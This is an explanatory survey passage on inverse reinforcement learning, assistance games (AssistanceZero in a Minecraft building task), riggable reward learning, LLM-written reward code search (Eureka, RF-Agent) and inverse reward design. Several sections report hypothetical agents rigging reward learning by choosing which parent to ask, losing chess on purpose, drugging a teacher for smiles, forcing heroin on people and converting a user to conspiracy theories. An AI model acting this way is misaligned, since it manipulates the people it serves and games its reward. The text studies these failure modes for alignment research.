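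A wrong traffic model can do more harm. In a merging scenario in the 2018 study, a planner that assumed other cars would hold their speed braked almost to a stop. One that assumed they would cooperate slowed only a little before merging, because the others opened a gap. A human driver who expects a gap will also merge confidently. If the learner's simulator contains only cars that hold their speed, the same manoeuvre sometimes ends in a crash there, and the learner has to find a reward that explains why the driver would take that risk.

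Suppose the driver merges nine times out of ten, the benefit of merging is 3, and the simulator wrongly gives merging a 20% chance of a collision. Under the exponential formula, odds of nine to one correspond to a difference in reward of about 2.2. The learner solves 3 − 0.2 × penalty = 2.2 and infers that the driver's penalty for a collision is only 4. The driver's actual penalty might be 1,000, and the driver might merge because the real risk is close to zero. A car that planned with the inferred reward in real traffic would accept far too high a risk of collision.

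Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this sensitivity is general. None of the standard models of how rewards produce behaviour can guarantee an accurate reward if the transition rule or the discount factor is even slightly wrong. This is partly because the terms in V from the feasible-set formula cancel along a trajectory only if the learner uses the right γ and P, and V can be arbitrarily large. If V is 1,000 in some state, an error of 0.001 in γ changes the reward for entering that state by 1, which equals the corridor robot's reward for a delivery.

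### Imperfect demonstrators

The assumption about the demonstrator can also be wrong. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for random mistakes but treats systematic ones as preferences. If a driver always brakes late, the learner infers that the driver prefers to brake late, even if the driver is only misjudging distances. Skalse and Abate describe an attempt to learn both the driver's reward and the driver's weaknesses from the same behaviour. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest joint explanation never rules out badly wrong ones.

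Research since the driving study has therefore paid more attention to the whole feasible set and to what a designer knows about the demonstrators. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the designer to state the most that each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible return. If a driver falls short by at most 0.1, a candidate reward that gives the best route 0.9 and the driver's route 0.7 is ruled out, but one that gives them 0.9 and 0.85 remains. Each additional demonstrator can rule out more candidates, and none has to be an expert.

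In one test, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL. Maximum-entropy IRL favours whatever the demonstrators do most often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

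They obtained a similar result with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred a perfect answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL and the 50% that a constant reward would have scored.

However, the designer's limits have to be right. If a driver falls short by 0.2 and the designer states a limit of 0.1, the method may exclude the true reward. When the real limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually.

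Constant rewards also remain in the set, because every policy is optimal under them. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward with the widest gap between the demonstrators and a deliberately poor policy, much as Ng and Russell did in 2000. Lazzati and Metelli instead average over a bounded part of the feasible set. They showed that planning with the average reward minimises expected loss across the candidate rewards if the designer has no reason to favour one over another.

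Kim and colleagues' demonstrators each acted alone. When drivers react to one another, the ambiguity that Freihaut and Ramponi described would remain even if every driver drove perfectly.

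## An assistant that infers one user's goal while it plans

Kurzer and colleagues inferred a reward from finished examples before planning with it. An assistant that works beside someone can infer and plan at the same time, because everything the person does is further evidence of what they want. If unsure, it can wait, or try something and see whether the person undoes it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant of this kind to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

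### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Before play starts, chance draws the goal θ from a known distribution and shows it to the person. At every step t both players act, and both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the assistant's. The pair's score is

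J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)]

The person chooses actions based on the state and θ. The assistant has to choose its actions based on the history h, the record of everything both players have done so far. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this version of the game in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The objective reward is R with the true θ, which the assistant can't compute. It can plan instead with the average over all the goals that are still possible:

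R̂ = Σ P(θ | h) × R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Suppose the assistant earns 1 for a correct block and −1 for an incorrect one, and it estimates a 70% chance that a plank belongs in a certain place and a 30% chance that the place should stay empty. Putting a plank there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance that a plank belongs there were 40%, the expected reward would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait until the person's next few moves made the plan clearer.

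Once the designer chooses a model of how the person behaves, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision process in which part of the state (here θ) is hidden. Solving one exactly is infeasible except in very small cases, and earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who both learn over many rounds. Their reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

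### The building game

Laidlaw and colleagues' game takes place on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Only the person sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. The reward is the drop in the number of blocks left to place or break. The houses came from participants in an earlier study, and the researchers kept some of them for testing. They estimate that there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

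AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero's search uses the reward and next state that follow from each move. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's hidden goal, and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero's network therefore has two additional outputs, which predict the goal and the person's next action.

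| Output | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which of the assistant's actions are promising | How often the search tried each action |
| Value | Total future reward | The reward that followed |
| Goal | Chance of each block type at each location | The true house |
| Person's action | Chance of each action by the person | What the simulated person did |

The goal output lets the search average over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses without listing them. The reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that location, so the search needs only ten probabilities for that location.

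### One simulation from selection to backup

Each simulation starts from the current history. The search picks the assistant's action with the highest score:

mean return + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the policy output gives to action a, n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took a from this history, and N is the total for all actions. The search first rescales the mean returns to run from 0 to 1. UCT normally tries every action once, which would be hopeless with thousands of them. This rule lets the network's policy decide which ones deserve a try. (The search also chooses in two stages, first the type of action and then the location and block.)

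Suppose nine simulations have passed through the current history, c is 1, and the policy assigns a probability of 0.5 each to placing a plank and waiting. Placing has three visits and a rescaled mean of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/4, or about 0.98. Waiting has six visits and a mean of 0.7 and scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.91, so the search picks placing the plank.

It then samples an action for the person from the network's predictions. Say the person places another plank next to the first. The building program computes the new grid, and the search adds both actions and the new grid to the history.

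The search then estimates the reward for the step. The goal output gave the assistant's plank a 70% chance of being right, so that plank is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The search judges the person's plank by the goal prediction after the move, because the person knows the goal and the move reveals something about it. If that prediction is 95%, the person's plank is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, and the step earns 1.3. The assistant's own move reveals nothing about the goal, so the search can use the earlier prediction for it, which makes the estimate less noisy.

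If earlier simulations have already reached this history, the search selects another pair of actions from there. Otherwise, it expands the tree by running the network on the history, which gives the four outputs, including an estimated future reward. Suppose the history is new and that estimate is 5. In the backup, with γ at 0.95, the simulation returns 1.3 + 0.95 × 5 = 6.05. If the three earlier simulations that placed the plank averaged 5.65 before rescaling, the new mean is 5.75.

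During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations per move and picks an action with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1.5. With 60 visits for placing the plank and 40 for waiting, it places the plank about 65% of the time.

### Results with simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard model-free method that learns a policy from rewards without predicting the results of its actions. They also trained two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated games with the goal removed, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. They made the second by training the first further to copy an expert human assistant.

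They tested the assistants on new houses with two kinds of simulated builder, one that imitated recorded people and one that combined imitation with planning. The table counts only the builder's actions that placed or broke a block.

| Builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
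| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Move prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Copy of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO had to learn both to infer the goal and to act on it from a single noisy reward, which depended on the builder's actions as well as its own. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version was rewarded only for its own blocks and had an added training signal for choosing the right block type. The researchers warned that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might gain by stopping the builder from working so that it could place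 the blocks itself.

The comparison with imitation is less even, because the copy of the expert had only nine recorded games with a human assistant to learn from, while AssistanceZero trained on millions of simulated steps. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the copy, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. They did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human ratings, the usual way to train chatbots, because single moves in the game are hard to rate.

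Turning off the search after training did not change the assistant's performance. Its policy output alone built 27.3% of the house with the imitation builder. The network had already learned from the search results, so the finished assistant could act without a simulator. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, the learned bonus was useful only while UCT was searching with it.

### Results with people

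Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the copy of the expert, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced human player, in an order that varied by person. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the copy of the expert and 4.0 for the human player. They needed significantly fewer actions to finish the house with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

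The study was small, and each participant could see an exact picture of the goal on the screen. Someone still deciding what kind of house to build would give the assistant less consistent evidence.

### The building world and the simulated person

Training used a simulated building world and a simulated person. The world was easier to simulate, because the researchers wrote its rules themselves and their program ran about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps in all. A real person taking one action a second would need about 95 days without a break to play that many steps.

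The researchers simulated the person using 18 recorded games by five people, with a human assistant in half of the games. They made eight models. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently. Three used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded actions. The other three used piKL, a tree search for reward that starts from the cloned network's predictions, which makes it more likely to choose moves that a person might make.

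The table compares four of the models with people who built alone. The prediction error is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual action.

| Model | Prediction error | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
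| People | – | 42% | 95% |

An error of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right action among thousands, while AlphaZero's error of 6.85 corresponds to about 0.1%. Behaviour cloning predicted single moves best, but its small mistakes accumulated over a game and it fell far behind real builders. piKL predicted nearly as well and built at a human pace. It matched people partly because the researchers chose the weight on imitation by comparing the results with the human data.

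They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the two models that only pursued reward produced the worst. An assistant that works well with one simulated person may not work well with another, so this was a useful check before the study with people. But six of the eight models learned from the same five people and could share any peculiarity in how those five played.

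The piKL builder also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so any teaching it does has to come from the recordings it imitates. Research reviewed in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that in the best joint solution, the person chooses some actions to teach the assistant, and the assistant interprets them as lessons. The paper finds exact solutions that include teaching, but only for problems in which a single step can be enough to determine what the person wants.

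### When the model of the person is wrong

A wrong model of the person makes the assistant misread the evidence. Suppose a builder adds a block on top of a wall, when the assistant had given a higher wall a probability of 0.3. If the assistant assumes an expert who is 50 times as likely to place that block when it belongs there as when it does not, Bayes' rule gives a higher wall a probability of

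0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.96

If the builder is a beginner who is only twice as likely to place the block when it belongs there than when it doesn't, the correct probability that it belongs there is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. An assistant that assumes the builder is an expert will build the rest of the wall because it calculates an expected reward of 0.91 per block, when the actual expected reward is about −0.08.

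An assistant that infers a user's goal while it plans can hurt the user's results if it has the wrong model of how the user chooses. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tests assistants on simulated people who are still learning which option is best for them. Assistants with a correct model of how these people learn improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. An assistant that assumed that they already knew the best option, and that they failed to choose it only through random slips, sometimes left them worse off than if they had chosen alone.

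Conversation makes the person harder to simulate. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed extending their method to chatbots by treating messages as actions and prompting a language model to play the user. But *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained to be good assistants play unrealistically cooperative users, who state their problem clearly and directly, and this makes the assistant's task look easier than it is. The study trained separate models to imitate users, and these revealed the user's goal more gradually and stayed in role better.

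The search is also hard to transfer to natural language because there are so many possible messages and goals. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing solvers for assistance games cannot handle natural language. Their method, REVOIR, looks only one exchange ahead. A language model proposes a few things the user might want and weighs them against the conversation. REVOIR then estimates whether asking a question would be better than acting.

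Suppose a user asks for an omelette and is equally likely to want dairy or non-dairy milk. The right omelette is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant gets only one try, acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. Asking first reveals which milk the user wants but takes effort from the user, which subtracts 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a mistake with the same effort, acting at once is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.95, which is better than asking.

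In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR, given a few example users, satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences. Another research group's model, fine-tuned to ask questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. For realism, REVOIR's model of the user differed from the program that played the user in the tests. However, both were language models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues left tests with real users for later.

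### An agent that chooses whom to ask

Even an agent with an accurate model of the person can go wrong, because it can use the model to get the answer it would like. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who will ask one parent and treat the answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 for becoming a banker, while the doctor reward function gives only 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the most reward by asking the mother, which means choosing the reward function instead of learning it.

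A learning process, in their definition, assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's history is complete. Averaging the reward functions over everything that might happen gives the expected result of learning:

Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R

The first sum runs over histories h and the second over reward functions R. The process is riggable if this average depends on the agent's policy π. It is uninfluenceable if each possible environment has its own reward function (or fixed probabilities for several) and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

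Whether the child's rule passes these tests depends on what the parents might say.

| Possible answers | Riggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | No | Yes |
| Each parent independently says either career with equal probability | No | No |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Yes | No |

When the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so its choice of parent can't change the average result. But in a family where the parents disagree, the result still depends on whom the child asks, so the correct career isn't a fact about that family.

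Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse also holds for expected rewards if the set of possible environments is large enough. Without that condition, an agent can still abuse a process it cannot rig. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, the agent is rewarded for winning, and it can swap its reward for the opponent's before the toss. Swapping leaves the average unchanged, since each reward still has probability one half. The agent will swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

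A riggable process can lead the child to ask the mother even when asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 that follows from asking the father. Yet if either career's reward function were held fixed, asking the father would have scored higher.

The researchers also trained agents in a small grid with money one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Its reward therefore stayed an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards, and it went for the money, scoring 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the doctor reward. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, although it could predict her answer. It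 scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 for going straight to the money.

Their remedy is to define the correct reward as the one the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. The agent's actions then cannot change which reward is correct. But if nobody asks the mother, predicting what she would have said again requires a model of her.

### Whether a fixed unknown reward is enough

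An assistance game with exact Bayesian updating passes both tests. Chance fixes θ before anyone acts, so each environment comes with its own reward function. The average belief after play is

Σ P(h | π) × P(θ | h) = Σ P(h, θ | π) = P(θ)

which is the starting probability, whatever the policy. Suppose the child in the example regards the two careers as equally likely to be right and the mother as correct 90% of the time. After asking, the child's probability for banker is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, so it still averages 0.5. If the child bribes the mother to say "banker", she will say it whichever career is right. The probability stays at 0.5, and the bribe has bought nothing.

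In an exchange with Armstrong in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that an optimal policy for an assistance game cannot rig learning relative to the game's own starting beliefs. Armstrong replied that the assistant also needs assumptions that connect behaviour to preferences, and these can be wrong. For example, most people would refuse heroin if asked whether they wanted it, but might ask for more once someone had given it to them. An assistant that assumes people always know and report what they want could explain both facts by concluding that people want heroin if they receive it before anyone asks. It could then force heroin on someone without rigging its learning, because it would expect the person to benefit. Shah agreed that assuming people are rational would probably be unsafe, and had claimed only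 that the failure would not be rigging.

AssistanceZero does not update exactly, so the proof does not cover it. Its search scores simulated steps using the goal network's predictions, which depend on what the assistant does. If some sequence of moves made the network wrongly confident about an easy goal, the search would favour that sequence. Training works against this because the network is trained to predict the true house, which the program provides. The true goal is not available when the assistant works with a real person on a real task. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the search favours moves that mislead the network in this way.

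An uninfluenceable learning process can also produce a bad reward. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the 2020 paper, gives the example of an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing can influence that belief, but the agent has an incentive to drug the teacher to get more smiles.

A deeper difficulty is that people's goals change, and an assistant can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing them to him earns a reward of −100 under his present preferences, then 100 at each later step under his new ones. A system that maximizes his total reward, scoring each step by the preferences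 he holds at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that scores every step by his initial preferences will not show him the theories, but if he had started as a believer, it would keep showing them to him.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count. Each could either reward the system for unwanted influence or make it so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations. An assistance game with a fixed θ avoids this problem by assuming that the person's goal doesn't change. That was reasonable for the builders in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, whose blueprint stayed the same throughout, but it would be less reasonable for an assistant that someone uses for years.

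## Searching for reward code with a language model and a simulator

Tree search, which chose an agent's actions in the earlier cases, can also choose among reward functions. A language model writes a reward function as program code, a simulated robot learns a policy with it, and the policy's score guides the next attempt. The designer can measure the goal automatically, so this is another version of the optimal reward problem, with programs as the candidate guidance rewards.

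Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the first fully automatic loop of this kind. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes. PPO trains a separate policy on each one. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task. The resulting rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. When GPT-4 received only the overall score, without the record of individual terms, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

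### RF-Agent's tree

Eureka carries only the best reward function into the next round, so it may discard one that needed just one more change. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree. Each node holds a short design idea, the reward code, the score of the policy trained with that code, and a record of the reward's terms during training. The root is empty, and its children are the language model's first attempts. Every later node starts from its parent.

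When RF-Agent expands a node, the language model writes eight new reward functions, using five kinds of edit.

| Edit | What the language model reads besides the parent | What it does | New nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural mutation | Nothing | Adds or removes terms | 2 |
| Parameter mutation | Nothing | Adjusts weights and other constants | 2 |
| Crossover | High-scoring nodes from the whole tree | Combines their useful terms | 2 |
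| Path reasoning | The parent's ancestors | Builds on the changes that helped | 1 |
| Different thought | Random nodes from other branches | Writes code with a different structure | 1 |

In one task, two robot hands had to swing a cup. A mutation added a reward for keeping the hands near the cup's handles, crossover added a term for steady rotation, and path reasoning added one for steady movement.

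If new code crashes, the language model receives the error message and fixes the code. It then rewrites the design idea to match the finished code, because later edits use both. Removing the design idea and this rewriting step lowered the score by 35% on a robot hand task and by 20% on a four-legged robot task.

To pick a node to expand, RF-Agent starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest score until it reaches a node without children. The score is a variant of UCT:

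(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ × [√(2 log(N(parent) + 1) / N(child)) + v]

Q is the child's value, which the first term rescales to between 0 and 1, and N counts visits. v comes from the language model, which is prompted to imagine how an expert would do the task and rate how well the code matches, from −1 to 1. A softmax then rescales the ratings. On hard tasks, the first policies often score close to zero, so their scores do little to guide the search. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to 0 as the search uses up its candidates.

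For example, suppose a parent has nine visits and two children, A and B. A has a rescaled value of 0.9 and eight visits, and B has a rescaled value of 0.5 and one visit. For both, v is 0.5. At the start of the search, A scores about 1.40 and B about 1.56, so the search moves to B, which it has explored less. Halfway through, λ is 0.2 and the same numbers give 1.15 for A and 1.03 for B, so the search moves to A.

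RF-Agent trains a policy with each new reward function and passes the results up the tree. At every node s on the way to the root, it updates

Q(s) ← 0.3 × Q(s) + 0.7 × (highest Q among the children of s)

and sets the visit count to the sum of the children's counts. If a node has a value of 0.4 and its best child scores 0.6, the node's value rises to 0.54. Ordinary UCT averages the results of all the simulations below a node, so seven failures would outweigh one success. Using the maximum makes sense here because the search only has to return one good reward function. A node's value can also fall below what its own code achieved. If the best child had scored 0.1, the value would have dropped to 0.19.

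### Results on 17 robot tasks

Gao and colleagues used seven tasks from Isaac Gym, a fast robot simulator, and ten from Bi-DexHands, in which two robot hands do things like close a door, stack blocks or pour from a kettle. The objective reward was a simple measure such as running speed or the share of successful attempts. They compared RF-Agent with Eureka, with rewards that the benchmarks' designers had written, and with Revolve, which evolves a population of reward functions.

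On Isaac Gym, each automatic method could try 80 reward functions per task. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the language model, on a scale where 0 matches learning from the objective reward alone and 1 matches the human-written reward. The last column gives the average without a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

| Reward | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
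| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The cabinet task dominates the average because the human-written reward barely worked on it. Policies trained with that reward succeeded in 11% of attempts, compared with 4% for the objective reward alone, so RF-Agent's 79% counts as nearly 11 on this scale. RF-Agent still did best on the other six tasks, but by much less. Its advantage on these six tasks was larger with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker language model. With that model, RF-Agent averaged about 1.25 on them and Eureka about 0.83.

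The experiments on Bi-DexHands used GPT-4o-mini and allowed 512 reward functions per task. Rewards from Eureka and Revolve succeeded less than half as often as human-written rewards at placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. RF-Agent's rewards succeeded as often as the human-written ones or slightly more often.

A language model might have memorized published rewards for well-known benchmarks, so Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for the four-legged robot. When trained with RF-Agent's reward, the robot managed to lie on its back in 73% of attempts, compared with 64% with Eureka's. It ran to a checkpoint and back in 82% of attempts, compared with 52% with Eureka's.

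Later comparisons on the two-handed tasks were less favourable to RF-Agent. With 80 training runs per search and a newer language model, *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported average success rates of 65% for RF-Agent and 66% for Eureka, although RF-Agent still did better on Isaac Gym. With 128 candidates and another new model, *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reported 71% for RF-Agent and 79% for Eureka. The paper's own method, in which a language-model agent reads the full history of results and decides what to try next, reached 92%.

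Li, Tan and Wang also logged tree searches like RF-Agent's on seven tasks. Of 684 candidates, 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. The tree stored these failures, but the language model could not learn from them. Both groups were promoting rival methods, and both allowed RF-Agent far fewer candidates than the 512 used in its original test on these tasks.

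### Why the search needs a simulator

Each candidate reward function requires a full training run. On four graphics cards, RF-Agent took an average of 9 hours per Isaac Gym task and 40 hours per Bi-DexHands task. The language model cost only about 32 cents for one of the running tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tree search does not reduce the number of training runs.

The standard training run on Bi-DexHands takes 100 million steps. At 60 steps a second, a real pair of robot hands would need about 19 days for one run and about 27 years for 512. The hands would also wear out, and somebody would have to put the objects back after each attempt. Trying only a few reward functions is not a good alternative, because *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate fails.

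RF-Agent only needs to restart the task many times under the same conditions, using little compute each time. It does not need to return to saved states in the middle of a task, which UCT does when it plans an agent's moves. The finished policy can run without the simulator or the language model.

Moving that policy to a real robot is a separate problem, because the simulator's physics is never exactly right. In *DrEureka* (2024), a language model wrote the reward and chose how to vary the simulated physics during training, so that the policy would still work when real physics differed from the simulation. *DrEureka* tested this on a four-legged robot that had to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

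A designer without a simulator can skip the reward and have a language model write the robot's control code. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the model observes one trial and then rewrites the code. This needs far fewer trials than training on a reward, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

### A reward for one learner

RF-Agent evaluates reward code only by what PPO, with particular settings, learns from it on a particular robot. A different learning algorithm could reverse the ranking of two reward functions, even on the same task. Ma and colleagues note that changing only an algorithm's settings can have a large effect.

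Chance also affects the ranking, because Eureka scores each candidate from a single training run. Suppose 80 reward functions are equally good, with a true average score of 0.5, and chance typically moves each result by about 0.1. The highest of the 80 results will average about 0.74, and the search will select that reward function even though it is no better than the others. Both Eureka and RF-Agent retrain with the winning reward several times before reporting its score, which corrects the inflated score but doesn't change which reward function was selected.

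Liu, Wang and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they removed parts of their method. The weakened versions often chose rewards that scored well during the search but poorly in the final test, which used new random seeds and training runs more than six times as long.

The score may also miss part of what the designer wants. Ma and colleagues had a person comment on how a simulated humanoid ran, and gave GPT-4 those comments in place of the automatic record. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one with the highest-scoring reward, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower one.

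### Overfitting by trial and error

The goal in the optimal reward problem is to fit a reward to one learner, which does no harm while the learner and the task stay the same. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when they change. It calls a reward function overfit if another function does worse in the settings used to choose the first but better across a wider range of settings.

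The test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by the objective. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The correlations between rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If many of the functions taught the agents almost nothing, their order would be mostly random, which would lower the correlations.

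Individual examples are more convincing. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. With another function, agents spent about 139,000 of a million steps without hunger using DDQN and about 15,000 using A2C, both standard deep-learning algorithms.

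Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. Fifteen of these 22 had rejected a function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted.

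Whether a reward function worked also depended on the layout of the grid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted functions made the intended behaviour optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy was to stay by the water and collect 0.5 a step instead of going to the food.

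Most participants rated how good each situation was, without working out how much reward the agent would accumulate by staying in it. They tried about four reward functions each on average. An automatic search tries 80 or 512, which gives it many more chances to find one that happens to suit its learner and scenes. But the study covered only one small task and did not test automatic search.

Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the objective reward and the guidance reward separate. Eureka and RF-Agent already do this, because the objective reward stays fixed while the guidance reward's code changes. Changing the learner then means repeating the search. Separating the rewards does not help a robot that meets something new after training, because the robot can use only the policy or the guidance reward.

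### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to handle scenes its designer did not consider. The robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence about the designer's goal, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

They describe the true goal by weights w on features such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. The designer writes a reward function that may differ from this goal but should produce good behaviour in the training environment. If φ̃ stands for the average features of that behaviour, its true reward is w·φ̃. The model of the designer is

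P(designed reward | w) = exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ) over all the reward functions the designer could have written, each with its own behaviour and features φ. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the goal:

P(w | designed reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

If the training environment has no lava, the lava feature is zero for every behaviour there. The weight on lava then drops out of both exp(β × w·φ̃) and Z(w). The designed reward therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, whatever weight the designer gave lava.

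For example, suppose the designer chooses a reward that sends the robot along a dirt path over one that sends it across two squares of grass. The routes don't differ in any other way, the weight on grass is initially equally likely to be −1 or 1, and β is 1. A designer who dislikes grass would make this choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, and one who likes grass would make it with probability 0.12. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 0.88 to grass being bad. If it started with equal probabilities that lava is worth −10 or 10, those probabilities don't change.

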